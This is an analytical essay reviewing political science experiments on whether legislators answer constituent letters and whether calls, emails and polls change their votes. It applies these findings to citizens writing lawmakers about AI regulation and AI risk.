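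Elected officials were 18 percentage points less likely to answer than unelected ones, such as the staff of government agencies. Because experimenters can't randomly assign who holds elected office, the cause of the gap is uncertain. Elected officials may answer less often because they get more mail, as Costa suggests, or researchers may have asked the two groups different things. An agency may not answer someone worried about AI more reliably than a legislator would. Britain's science ministry was slow to answer even letters from members of Parliament.

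Unelected officials also treat some groups differently. LSE's *New research finds little evidence of anti-black racial bias* (2016) describes an experiment in which Einstein and Glick emailed more than 1,000 American public housing authorities to ask for help. The officials did not appear to discriminate against Black writers, and Costa puts their reply rate 3.2 points higher for Black writers than for white ones. But they were less likely to greet writers with Hispanic names by name, a difference that reply rates don't capture and that could discourage an applicant from following up.

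In another experiment, White, Nathan and Faller contacted local election officials, who answered roughly 70% of messages. Costa reports that the bias against Latino writers was 7.5 points smaller in places covered by the Voting Rights Act, a federal law against racial discrimination in voting. The law may have reduced the bias, but it also tended to cover places with many Latino residents, where officials had more reason to care about Latino votes.

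The evidence on whether electoral pressure makes legislators more responsive is less clear than Costa's summary suggests. She writes that no study testing this found more replies from legislators who faced re-election or a close race. But Butler and Broockman's appendix shows that legislators running for re-election were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to respond. This is only a correlation, though it fits the common-sense view that legislators who need votes are more likely to reply.

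### Where writers live and who they are

Living in a legislator's district improves the chance of a reply far more than having a favored name does. For *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests*, Broockman (2013) emailed all 6,928 US state legislators as Tyrone Washington, a name that signals a Black man, to ask for help signing up for unemployment benefits. Tyrone said he lived either in the legislator's district or in a distant city in the same state. Of the 5,593 usable emails, legislators answered 55.5% of those in which he claimed to live in their district and 28.9% of those in which he claimed to live outside it.

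Broockman asked why Black politicians do more for Black people. They might care more about them (intrinsic motivation) or depend more on their votes. A man in a distant city can't vote for the legislator, so one who still answers him presumably has some other reason. When Tyrone was said to live outside the district, the reply rate fell by 27.5 percentage points among legislators who weren't Black, but by only 14.7 points among Black legislators.

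That difference of 12.8 points is good evidence for intrinsic motivation, but it isn't conclusive. Broockman judged the 364 Black legislators too few to send some of them emails from a white man, so the experiment can't rule out that Black legislators are simply more helpful to strangers of any race.

The out-of-district reply rate of 28.9% is a bad sign for people who want to write to a powerful committee chair elsewhere about AI. That rate was for a routine request, and a letter about policy would presumably get a reply less often.

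*Doubling Down* (Mendez and Grose, 2018) tested whether groups who lose out on policy still get good service from their representatives, as some scholars have argued. The experiment randomly assigned legislators in 28 US legislative chambers to hear from Latino or white constituents. Legislators who supported voter identification laws, which could affect minorities more, were also less likely to answer Latino writers. In a 2014 version of the study that Costa includes, legislators answered about 40% of messages from Latino writers and 49% of messages from the other group, presumably white writers.

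Mendez and Grose couldn't randomly assign legislators' views on voter identification, so another trait, such as party, may explain both support for voter identification laws and the missing replies. Even so, Latino constituents of legislators who supported these laws fared worse on service as well as on policy.

A similar theory about class holds that politicians give policy to the rich and services to the poor. Carnes and Holbein (2019) tested the part about services in four experiments on American state and local officials. Their collaborators sent the officials simple requests that mentioned a randomly chosen occupation or financial situation. Class made no detectable difference to the responses, and the estimates were precise. Poorer people may have less influence on policy, but officials don't seem to compensate with better service.

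*How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators* (Schakel, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) found a small class bias in Europe. The researchers emailed members of the German, Dutch and British parliaments twice in late 2020 to ask what they and their party would do about the COVID-19 pandemic. The fictional sender was a lawyer or a cleaner, had a majority or a minority name, and either supported the member's party or didn't mention supporting one. Because the researchers assigned each trait independently, they could isolate the effect of class by comparing all the lawyers with all the cleaners.

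Members or their staff answered 43% of the emails overall, with rates ranging from 34% in the Netherlands to 45% in Germany and Britain. Schakel and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 4, with one point each for replying, replying faster than the median, writing more than the median and answering the question. Responses to lawyers scored 0.130 points higher than responses to cleaners. Responses to party supporters scored 0.134 points higher than responses to people who mentioned no party, and supporters were about six percentage points more likely to get a reply. Having a minority name made no difference on average.

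The class effect is less certain than this suggests. It was absent in the Netherlands, and both it and the party effect fall just short of statistical significance when the calculation allows for members of the same parliament behaving alike. The contrast with Carnes and Holbein may also be due more to the type of message than to the continent, because the officials in their study received simple requests while the European legislators received a question about policy.

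The result on ethnicity also can't be generalized to all of Europe. In a Danish experiment that Schakel and colleagues cite, local councillors who were asked where to vote replied to people with Middle Eastern names 16 percentage points less often than to people with Danish names. Councillors replied more often overall when the writer said they planned to vote for them, but the gap did not narrow.

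### Requests for help and letters about policy

A letter asking Congress to regulate AI is a policy letter, and offices seem to give those lower priority. In *A field experiment on legislators' home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope (2012) arranged for real people to send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. State and federal offices both responded more to requests for service than to letters about policy. This fits the idea that helpful legislators earn leeway to pursue their own policy goals. Replying about policy is also riskier than replying about a late benefit payment, because the letter writer may learn that the legislator disagrees.

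Costa's meta-analysis contains two very different estimates of how much more often officials answer service requests than policy messages. In her main analysis, the difference was 0.3 percentage points, which is effectively zero. When she adjusted for differences between studies, it rose to 25 points. She emphasizes the first estimate, but 34 of the 41 experiments used service requests, so it mostly compares a few policy experiments with many others that differed in many ways. The second estimate depends on studies that sent both kinds of message, which is a fairer comparison.

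I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of 25, though. The model behind it fits 31 observations almost perfectly, which suggests that it has too many parameters for so little data.

British evidence is consistent with this. Bolet and Campbell (2024), in *Does (Non-)Localness Affect MPs' Levels of Responsiveness?*, analyzed the British emails from the three-country experiment and found that 78% received a reply. An earlier British experiment that used a service request had a 91% reply rate, and Bolet and Campbell suggest that the type of request may explain the difference.

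### When the writer disagrees

Many people who write to their representative about AI will want something the representative opposes, and American research suggests that this affects how legislators respond. Costa notes that some studies find legislators tailor their replies to the constituent's policy preferences, and the legislators in Butler and Broockman's experiment favored people from their own party.

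Bischof and colleagues tested whether British MPs do the same in *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026), using real constituents with real opinions. *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents* (Bischof, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The researchers paid students to recruit voters through their universities, families and home towns, and looked for pairs in the same constituency who disagreed about an issue. With each voter's consent, the researchers opened an email account in that person's name and sent the MP a message the voter had approved. In total, 291 voters sent 624 emails to 102 MPs on nine issues, including Brexit, student finance and immigration.

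According to The House, 63% of MPs sent a holding reply, which acknowledges a message without dealing with it, and 46% of those contacted sent a substantive one. Neither the rate nor the content of replies depended on whether the writer agreed with the MP's party. It also made no difference whether the MP held a marginal seat or had rebelled against the party on the issue.

This is encouraging for anyone who writes to an MP with an unwelcome view about AI, but the study could have missed a bias of five points, like the party gap in Butler and Broockman's experiment. If half of the 624 emails came from people who agreed with the MP's party, the formula above gives a standard error of about four points. Matching voters within constituencies should reduce that only somewhat.

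The 46% is also much higher than the roughly 18% of emails that got a substantive answer in the experiment that Bolet and Campbell analyzed, where about 77% of the replies only asked for the writer's contact details. Those emails came from invented people and gave no home address. The emails from real voters included one, because interviews with students who had worked for MPs showed that offices won't answer properly until they have confirmed that the writer is a constituent. The two studies differed in other ways, including the pandemic, but adding a home address is probably the easiest way to improve a letter.

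Bolet and Campbell mainly wanted to know whether MPs born near their constituencies behave differently. They found no overall difference in reply rates. However, the advantage for party supporters was about 13 percentage points larger among the least local MPs than among the most local, and the advantage for women was larger by a similar amount. Both results are tentative because the study had data on only 487 of the 650 MPs, and the party result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

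### Deception and the reaction in Parliament

In most audit experiments, researchers deceive the officials they study. The legislators in Butler and Broockman's experiment didn't know that they were taking part in research or that DeShawn and Jake were invented. Replying also took up their offices' time. The median reply was only 49 words long, but there were 2,747 replies, so at five minutes each the experiment would have used about 229 hours of office time. Legislatures are small and researchers keep returning to them, so the time taken from any one office can add up.

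The strongest reaction came in Britain. Campbell and Bolet ran the British part of the three-country experiment in November and December 2020, and describe the response in *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (2021). Their university's ethics committee required them to tell MPs about the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 161 of the 650 MPs did. MPs complained that the researchers had deceived them and wasted their staff's time during a pandemic, and that the method was unlikely to produce significant results. One told the researchers they had "brought shame on" their university, though a few others thought the study reasonable. According to *The House* magazine, the Speaker suggested that the study might be a contempt of the House, meaning an offense against Parliament.

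Campbell and Bolet apologized for the distress to MPs' staff and said they regretted the timing, but they still defend the design. They argue that interviews and surveys can't replace an experiment because MPs may be unaware of their own biases or unwilling to admit them. Each MP received only two short emails, a small burden for an office that gets about 100 items of correspondence a day in normal times. Campbell and Bolet also argue that elected politicians hold enough power to justify this kind of scrutiny without their consent, and they blame much of the damage on the message that revealed the study. Their German and Dutch colleagues didn't have to send one. A planned Danish study didn't go ahead because the university would have let the researchers use data only from politicians who opted in.

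Bischof and colleagues think researchers have become too quick to use fictitious identities. They point out that an office that suspects a message is fake may ignore it or answer more carefully than usual, which would distort the results. Congressional staff already suspect that many form letters are sent without the named constituent's knowledge. Researchers have since sent legislators letters written by GPT-3, an AI language model, so such suspicion may well grow.

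Using real constituents has limits too. Campbell and Bolet say they would have needed about 1,300 people, two in every constituency, and would then have had to ask them to pretend to be someone else. Schakel and colleagues add that the method gives researchers less control, makes MPs' replies harder to keep confidential, and still leaves MPs unaware that they are in a study. Both approaches are reasonable because the studies asked different questions. An experimenter can't randomly assign a real voter a new name or job, but can easily find two voters who disagree. Real constituents are therefore the better choice for studying how offices treat opinions about AI.

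### What to expect from a letter about AI

If 46 constituents wrote personal letters about AI to one House office in a year, about 24 would get an answer at Costa's average rate of 53%. If the response rate for policy letters is 25 points lower than that average, which is based mostly on service requests, the number falls to about 13. These are rough guesses, but it would be surprising if every writer got a reply that addressed their point.

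A Latino writer would probably be less likely to get a reply than a white writer, and a writer from another district much less likely than a constituent. If the European result on class holds elsewhere, people in working-class jobs would also be slightly less likely to get a reply.

Party probably matters less for AI now than for most issues, because a letter asking for safety rules gives few clues about how its writer votes. This could change. In *Can I Get a Coronavirus Test*, Yeung sent state legislators several routine requests and one about coronavirus testing, which had become politicized. Republicans were 5.3% less likely than Democrats to answer the testing question. If one party becomes identified with AI safety, the other party's offices may become less willing to answer even neutral questions about it.

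The preference for service requests also favors some fears about AI over others. A man who lost his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice can ask his representative's office for help with the bank or the police, and the office has good reason to provide it. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI has no personal problem for a caseworker to solve, so she can only ask for a policy.

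A reply doesn't show that the office recorded the constituent's view, since many of the House offices Abernathy surveyed didn't note which side a constituent took. An email that got no answer may still have been counted, because nearly all of those offices logged every email. None of the experiments above compared replies with offices' databases, so they can't show how often offices reply without recording a view or log an email without replying.

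A reply is even weaker evidence that the letter mattered. Legislators benefit from replying whatever they think of the request. Butler, Karpowitz and Pope (2018), in *Who Gets the Credit?*, found that constituents who heard back from their own member of Congress thought better of that member. The British MPs answered supporters and opponents at similar rates, but that doesn't show whether they took either view seriously. Reply rates also don't show how letter writers fare against donors or lobbyists, who may get a meeting instead.

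## Whether hearing from constituents changes what lawmakers believe and do

Political scientists measure how well lawmakers know public opinion by asking them to estimate what their constituents think and comparing the answers with polls. Lawmakers are often wrong, so they could learn something from hearing from constituents. A few experiments have randomly chosen which legislators hear from the public to test whether letters and calls correct these mistakes.

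### What lawmakers think the public wants

The classic study is *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes. After the 1958 election, they interviewed members of the US House and compared what the members thought their districts wanted with a survey of voters in 116 districts. The correlation between perceived and actual opinion was 0.19 for foreign affairs, 0.17 for social welfare and 0.63 for civil rights, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means perceptions rise exactly in line with opinion. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in district opinion accounted for about 4% of the variation in members' perceptions on foreign affairs and about 40% on civil rights.

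Members probably knew more about opinion in their districts than the lowest correlations suggest. Miller and Stokes had few respondents in most districts, and a noisy measure of district opinion lowers the correlation even if members guess perfectly. Opinion on civil rights also differed sharply between the South and the rest of the country, which made districts easy to tell apart. AI looks more like foreign affairs, since few voters rank it highly and unease about it crosses party lines. A member might not know whether the district is more worried about AI than its neighbors, but this would matter little, because a national poll would give a fair idea of opinion in most districts.

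A correlation also can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If every member guessed 20 points too low, the correlation could still be a perfect 1. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, looked for shared errors in 2012 and 2014 surveys of 3,765 politicians. On nine issues, state legislative politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republican politicians were further off. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, which may partly explain the error, because anyone who judged a district by its mail would have been misled.

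Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to test whether the error was peculiar to the United States. Most of these politicians also overestimated how conservative voters were. The habits of Republican letter writers can't explain the error outside the United States. Either conservatives are more vocal in several countries or politicians also misjudge voters for other reasons, such as assuming that voters agree with them or mixing mainly with affluent people.

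Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about a hundred senior staff on five issues, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged their constituents' opinions more, and staff in general tended to think that constituents agreed with them. The correlation with business groups doesn't show that they caused the errors, because an office that already thinks its district is pro-business may be more willing to talk to business. It is still a bad sign for AI policy, because many offices need outside help with such a technical subject and companies have the most expertise to offer.

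Staff seem to have been about right on the salience of AI, since few of those in the Punchbowl survey expected it to be a top issue and few voters named it as one. But staff could still easily misjudge how many people want AI companies to meet safety standards, by assuming that people who don't rank an issue highly have no view on it.

Letters may do little to correct such a mistake, because officials discount people who disagree with them. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) describes two online surveys in which the political scientists Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local policymakers a hypothetical letter for or against a controversial policy. The policymakers rated writers who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan then asked elected local officials to judge an email about raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed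 with the writer gave lower ratings on all five measures, including the writer's sincerity and how typical the writer was of the community.

Officials rated the writer's understanding higher when the email summarized and cited a study. Citing a study worked better than claiming to have read a lot about the subject. This finding is useful for someone writing about loss of control of AI, which an unsympathetic official could easily dismiss as science fiction. But the officials were rating an imaginary person, and they could consider a writer well informed and still vote the other way.

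### Four experiments on legislators

Bergan (2009) randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators got emails from a campaign's supporters. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, did the same with phone calls in Michigan. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, gave New Mexico legislators polls of their own districts. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered legislators similar information and tested whether they then judged opinion more accurately.

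| Experiment | Legislators in the study | What the treated legislators got | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | 120 | About three emails each in favor of smoke-free workplaces | Support on key votes was 20 percentage points higher |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | 148 | Calls in favor of an anti-bullying bill, with a target of 22, 33 or 65 | Support on the final vote was about 12 points higher |
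| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | The state legislature, half of it treated | Results of a poll on the governor's spending plans | Votes followed district opinion much more closely |
| Kalla and Porter, several states | 2,346 | An invitation to look up constituents' opinions online | Few looked, and those who did were no more accurate |

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

The New Hampshire emails were part of a real campaign by the coalition Clean Air Works for New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the education advocacy group 50CAN, explains that the coalition's software let it direct supporters' emails to the legislators in the treatment group. The emails raised support on two pivotal votes but not on procedural ones.

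Twenty points is a surprisingly large effect for three emails. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether messaging campaigns are worth the money, points out that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which makes the effect more believable. Three emails amount to one for every 1,000 residents, and the legislator may well know some of the writers.

The estimate is also imprecise. If half of the 120 legislators were in each group and about half of them supported the bills, the formula used earlier for reply rates gives a standard error of:

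√( 0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60 ) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes could narrow it, but the true effect might still be a small fraction of 20 points or well above it.

Michigan was a harder test because its legislators represent many more people, about 91,000 each in the state House. Bergan and Cole worked with the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, which wanted a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. To make the groups alike, they sorted legislators by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and several other traits before randomly assigning them. A consulting firm phoned residents over two weeks, read them a short account of a student who had taken his own life after older students assaulted him, and asked them to urge their legislator to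 vote yes. It connected anyone who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, estimates that constituents' calls changed legislators' support for a bill by 11 to 12 percentage points. If the control group and the three treatment groups were equal in size, 37 legislators received no calls and 111 did. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 9 points if half of the legislators supported the bill, or 7 if 85% did. Either way, the confidence interval for a 12-point effect would include zero. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that the result was statistically significant, which is possible because Bergan and Cole also adjusted for how liberal or conservative each legislator's past votes were. Still, an effect half as large, or nearly twice as large, would fit the data quite well.

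Bergan also reports that the number of calls made no difference once a legislator had received any. He suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most issues, so a few calls may be enough. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. With 37 legislators in each group, the standard error for comparing 22 calls with 65 is up to 12 points, so Bergan and Cole would probably have missed a real difference of 10 points.

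Bergan and Cole also had difficulty finding out which legislators respond most. They tested ten traits, including party, seniority and the closeness of the last election, and only the difference between the parties was statistically significant. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They allowed for this and rightly gave the party result little weight.

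The callers in Michigan were real constituents who agreed with the bill, but they didn't call on their own initiative. An advocacy group chose the subject and wrote the request, and a hired firm found the callers. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that constituents can influence a vote, but also that an organization with money can get them to do it. A trade association opposed to AI regulation could hire the same kind of firm to find residents who sincerely agree with its script.

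If a campaign reached all 110 members of the Michigan House, an effect of 12 percentage points would shift about 13 votes. That would change the outcome of a close vote but not of most others. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to account for this by combining data on past vote margins in Congress with effects smaller than those the experiments found. It estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, or roughly 4,100 for each member of Congress.

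The estimate is a useful reminder that changing a vote rarely changes the law, but it is a poor guide to how many messages a campaign needs. Its model assumes every message adds the same small effect, whereas there was no sign in Michigan that more calls had more effect. If the first few messages to a legislator have nearly all the effect, a campaign would do better to spread its messages across many legislators, and it could need far fewer. The essay gets its figure for Congress by scaling up from Michigan's population and then doubling the result, because no experiment on congressional votes was available.

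### Polls that legislators received and polls they ignored

A phone call shows a legislator that one person cares about a bill, but not what the rest of the district thinks. Butler and Nickerson tested whether learning their district's opinion would affect how legislators voted. During a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave half of the legislators the results for their own districts.

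They didn't expect the information to make everyone vote the same way. A legislator whose constituents liked the plan should have become more likely to vote yes, and one whose constituents disliked it more likely to vote no. These changes could cancel out, so comparing the two groups' overall support for the bill could miss the effect entirely. A simple way to write the relationship is:

chance of voting yes = a + b × support + c × informed + d × (support × informed)

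Here "support" is the share of the district in favor, and "informed" is 1 for legislators who received the poll and 0 for the others. Among uninformed legislators, b measures how closely votes follow opinion. Among informed ones, b + d measures this, so d is the change due to the information. According to 50CAN, district support and votes were almost uncorrelated among uninformed legislators, but informed ones were much more likely to vote yes where support was higher.

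This is the most encouraging of the four experiments for representative government, because the legislators evidently moved toward what most people in their districts wanted, not just what a few callers wanted. But it covered only one bill in one short session of a 112-seat legislature. The polls were also rough. If Butler and Nickerson's respondents were spread evenly across the 70 House districts, each district had about 150, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

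Legislators may also have shared the results with each other. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) points out that the original analysis didn't allow for this. If informed legislators told uninformed colleagues what voters thought, and those colleagues acted on it, the two groups would have become more alike, so comparing them would have understated the effect. The same could happen with letters about AI, since a legislator who gets fifty of them may mention them to colleagues.

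Kalla and Porter got much less encouraging results when they invited legislators to use an online dashboard that estimated their constituents' opinions from a large 2016 national survey. According to a summary by the website PoliSciData, 11% of legislators looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging constituents' opinions afterwards.

*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the work, concludes that most state legislators "do not care about learning public opinion". That goes too far, because legislators get a lot of unsolicited email, staff may have deleted the invitation, and some legislators may trust their own conversations more than an academic website. Ignoring an offer of data shows that they didn't think this particular source was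 worth their time.

The finding on accuracy is also weaker than the finding on interest. Even if all 2,346 legislators had been in the first experiment, 11% would be only about 258 people, and researchers could measure accuracy only for those who also answered a survey. They could have missed a moderate improvement in a group that small. But the low interest is hard to dismiss, and it gives reason to doubt that publishing more polls on AI will be enough to inform legislators.

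### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from whether legislators received the information. In Michigan, office staff had to answer the phone, and callers made a single request. The legislators in Kalla and Porter's study had to open an email, visit a website and read the results, and about nine in ten didn't, even in the more successful experiment. Their study therefore mainly tests whether legislators seek out public opinion, while the other three test what happens when someone brings it to them.

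The information was also more useful in the first three experiments because legislators in New Hampshire, Michigan and New Mexico were about to vote on the subject constituents had raised. A dashboard of opinions on many policies gives a legislator nothing to act on that day. The experiments also measured different outcomes. The first three counted votes, while Kalla and Porter tested how accurately legislators understood opinion in their districts. The Michigan calls could have changed votes without improving that understanding, for instance if legislators wanted to avoid annoying the callers.

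Low public attention may have helped. Bergan notes that anti-bullying laws got little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on them. He expects smaller effects on more publicized and polarizing issues. There was also little competing pressure in Michigan, where Bergan and Cole report few other campaign activities, although some coalition members lobbied directly and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. Discussing the New Mexico result, 50CAN similarly warns that polls may matter less when an issue is already intensely debated.

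But messages may not help even on low-salience issues. In a survey of state legislators, whose abstract National Affairs reprints, the volume of messages had no effect on legislators' responses to higher-salience issues and a negative effect on lower-salience ones. The survey's author argues that mass messages have become too easy to send to be informative, so legislators go by whether they trust the source. The results may differ from Michigan's because a few calls from constituents look sincere, while a lot of mail about an obscure bill looks organized. Or legislators answering a survey may not like to admit that volume affects them.

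Chance and publication bias could account for some of the difference too. Journals have tended to prefer positive results, and small experiments produce them only when their estimates are large, so the published studies can overstate how well emails work. With a standard error of 9 points, an estimate has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5 points, such an experiment would find a significant effect in the right direction only about 8% of the time, and its estimate would then be at least three and a half times the true effect.

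Nobody can tell from two published experiments how many unsuccessful ones went unreported. Null results do get published in this field, including Kalla and Porter's. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, also reports no effect in four experiments with professional lobbyists. The email and phone experiments suggest that contact from constituents can change some votes on low-profile state bills, but the true effects are probably smaller than the 12 and 20 points reported.

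### A changed answer instead of a changed vote

Legislators can also respond to a letter by tailoring their reply to the writer's views. In an experiment that 50CAN describes, Christian Grose and colleagues spent eight weeks sending all 100 US senators letters from constituents who favored immigration and constituents who opposed it. Eighty-six senators replied at least once, and 56 answered both sides. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done in favor of immigration when they wrote to a supporter.

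The replies could mislead without being false, because a senator with a mixed record can tell each side only about the parts it will like. The researchers then showed passages from the letters to 1,195 survey respondents. Those who read a letter aimed at people with the opposite view were 34.5 percentage points less likely to identify the senator's position correctly than those who read an untargeted letter. Tailored letters also improved readers' opinion of the senator.

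AI policy covers enough issues that legislators can tell different people about different votes. A senator who opposes safety testing for advanced systems could answer a worried constituent by describing a vote against AI-generated child abuse images, and tell a technology investor about a vote against new regulation. The constituent would be reassured about a risk that the senator has done nothing to reduce. A request about a specific bill is harder to dodge, because the constituent can check whether the reply gives a position on it.

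### What state legislators think about AI

How much constituents can change legislators' views depends partly on what legislators already believe. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislative offices about AI between late 2021 and early 2022, to follow up an earlier study of emails to legislators about AI policy. Of the 129 respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing it carefully. The parties agreed on some questions but disagreed strongly on others.

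| View | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |

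With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 18 points between the parties. The gaps on regulation, weapons and policing are larger than that, but the one on labor isn't. The parties' figures on ethical risks were similar, so any real difference was probably not very large, but the sample is too small to prove that they agreed.

The survey has more serious limits than its size. About 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and those interested in AI were presumably more likely to respond. Nobody responded from California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, or from Texas. The survey also predates ChatGPT, released in November 2022, so few constituents had raised AI with the legislators who answered. A legislator who told the survey they wanted "careful management" of AI could easily oppose a particular bill now.

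Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators who they thought was most important to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and also ranked members of the public somewhat higher. Democrats ranked academics, the federal government and international bodies higher than Republicans did. On ethical and social implications specifically, both parties ranked academics second on average. A constituent who cites an academic study may therefore have an advantage with either party, which fits Bergan's results on the minimum wage.

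There is less evidence from local government, and most of it concerns how officials would use AI. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in which local policymakers of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, a use that officials can favor while still fearing more advanced systems.

None of these results shows whether officials know what the public thinks about AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask officials to estimate, for example, the share of their constituents who want mandatory safety tests, and then poll those constituents on the same question. If legislators underestimate support for testing, advocates could change votes by telling them about it. If legislators already know about the support and vote no anyway, advocates would do better to show that voters will remember how they voted.

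### Which of these conditions AI risk meets

A campaign about AI risk can sometimes meet the most important condition, a concrete bill close to a vote. State legislatures have considered many AI bills, and a legislator who gets twenty calls about one of them is in much the same position as the legislators in Michigan. But many letters about advanced AI don't ask for anything that specific. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that form letters from the advocacy group ControlAI and from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed concern about the risk without naming any legislation. The experiments on votes give little reason to expect such letters to have much effect, though the letters might still lead a legislator to take an interest before a bill exists.

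AI is a low-salience issue for voters, as bullying was, but it gets constant news coverage, and AI companies have large sums at stake in how governments regulate it. Legislators risked little by requiring schools to write an anti-bullying policy, whereas voting for strict rules on AI could lose them donors or an employer's goodwill. The calls in Michigan may have worked largely because nobody else was pressing legislators hard to vote the other way.

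Jacobson and colleagues traced four early state debates on AI, when the parties' positions were still unsettled, and found that the outcome depended on how supporters described the problem. In Idaho in 2019, sponsors of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first talked about racial bias and met resistance. They then stressed transparency and won a unanimous vote. Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing stayed focused on discrimination and passed on party lines. Loss of control over AI doesn't obviously fit into these older disputes, so lawmakers may stay open to persuasion on it for longer. But Jacobson and colleagues found that opportunities for bipartisan agreement shrank as lobbying became better coordinated and bills proposed stronger rules.

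Constituents writing to Congress are also at a disadvantage because each member represents many more people than a state legislator in New Hampshire or Michigan does. One email per 1,000 residents, the rate in New Hampshire, would be about 760 emails to a US House office. One call per 4,100 residents, the lowest rate in the Michigan House, would be about 185 calls in two weeks. Both are far more than the 46 letters a year estimated earlier for one district. The comparison is crude because legislators may respond to the number of messages rather than the number per resident. Still, an office that already hears from 1,000 people a week is less likely to notice a few more messages than a part-time legislator is.

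State legislatures are therefore where ordinary constituents are most likely to affect AI policy. If publicity and opposition reduced the effect of calls about a state AI bill to 4 percentage points, a third of what Bergan and Cole found, reaching every member of a 110-member chamber would gain about four votes. That would be enough to pass a bill that needs 56 votes and would otherwise get 52, but it wouldn't help a bill that the leadership never brings to the floor.

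## Messages to lawmakers about AI: one experiment and several campaigns

The experiments on legislators' votes dealt with smoking, bullying and state budgets. The main field experiment on messages about AI measured whether legislative offices clicked on a link or came to a webinar, which is easier to observe than votes. Since then, campaigns about advanced AI have sent lawmakers thousands of emails and held hundreds of meetings with them. The campaigns' figures are more recent and more relevant, but the campaigns did not choose at random which lawmakers to contact.

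### Emails from a think tank

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, wanted to know whether stories get legislators' attention as well as expert information does on such a technical subject. They describe their experiment in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. In late 2021 they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails invited offices to a webinar for state legislators that December, and the researchers randomly varied what else they contained:

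- A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- Expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet.
- Background on the think tank and a link to its website. These emails were the control, the baseline for judging the others.

Each kind of email had two versions, making six emails in all. One version framed AI as an issue of economic and technological competition, and the other stressed its ethical implications. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

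Engagement was 34% higher with a story than with the control email, and 28% higher with expert information. The ethical and economic versions did equally well with both parties. In an article about the study, Schiff and Schiff put the increase for stories at 30% and call stories "at least as persuasive" as expertise. "Persuasive" is too strong, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

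These percentages are relative to the control group, so how much they matter depends on how many control offices engaged. If the researchers divided the offices equally, about 2,430 received each kind of content. If 5% of the control offices engaged, a 34% rise would bring that to 6.7%, or about 40 more offices. If 20% engaged, it would bring that to 26.8%, or about 165 more. In either case, the gap between stories and expert information would be no larger than its standard error, so we can't tell from the experiment which works better.

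The control email also gave offices less reason to click, because it linked to an organization's website while the other emails offered a story or a fact sheet. Some of the increase may therefore come from offering something specific to read, whatever its style.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources may need outside information most but are the least likely to follow it up. The difference between states with and without AI laws may have faded since 2021, as more states have taken up AI bills.

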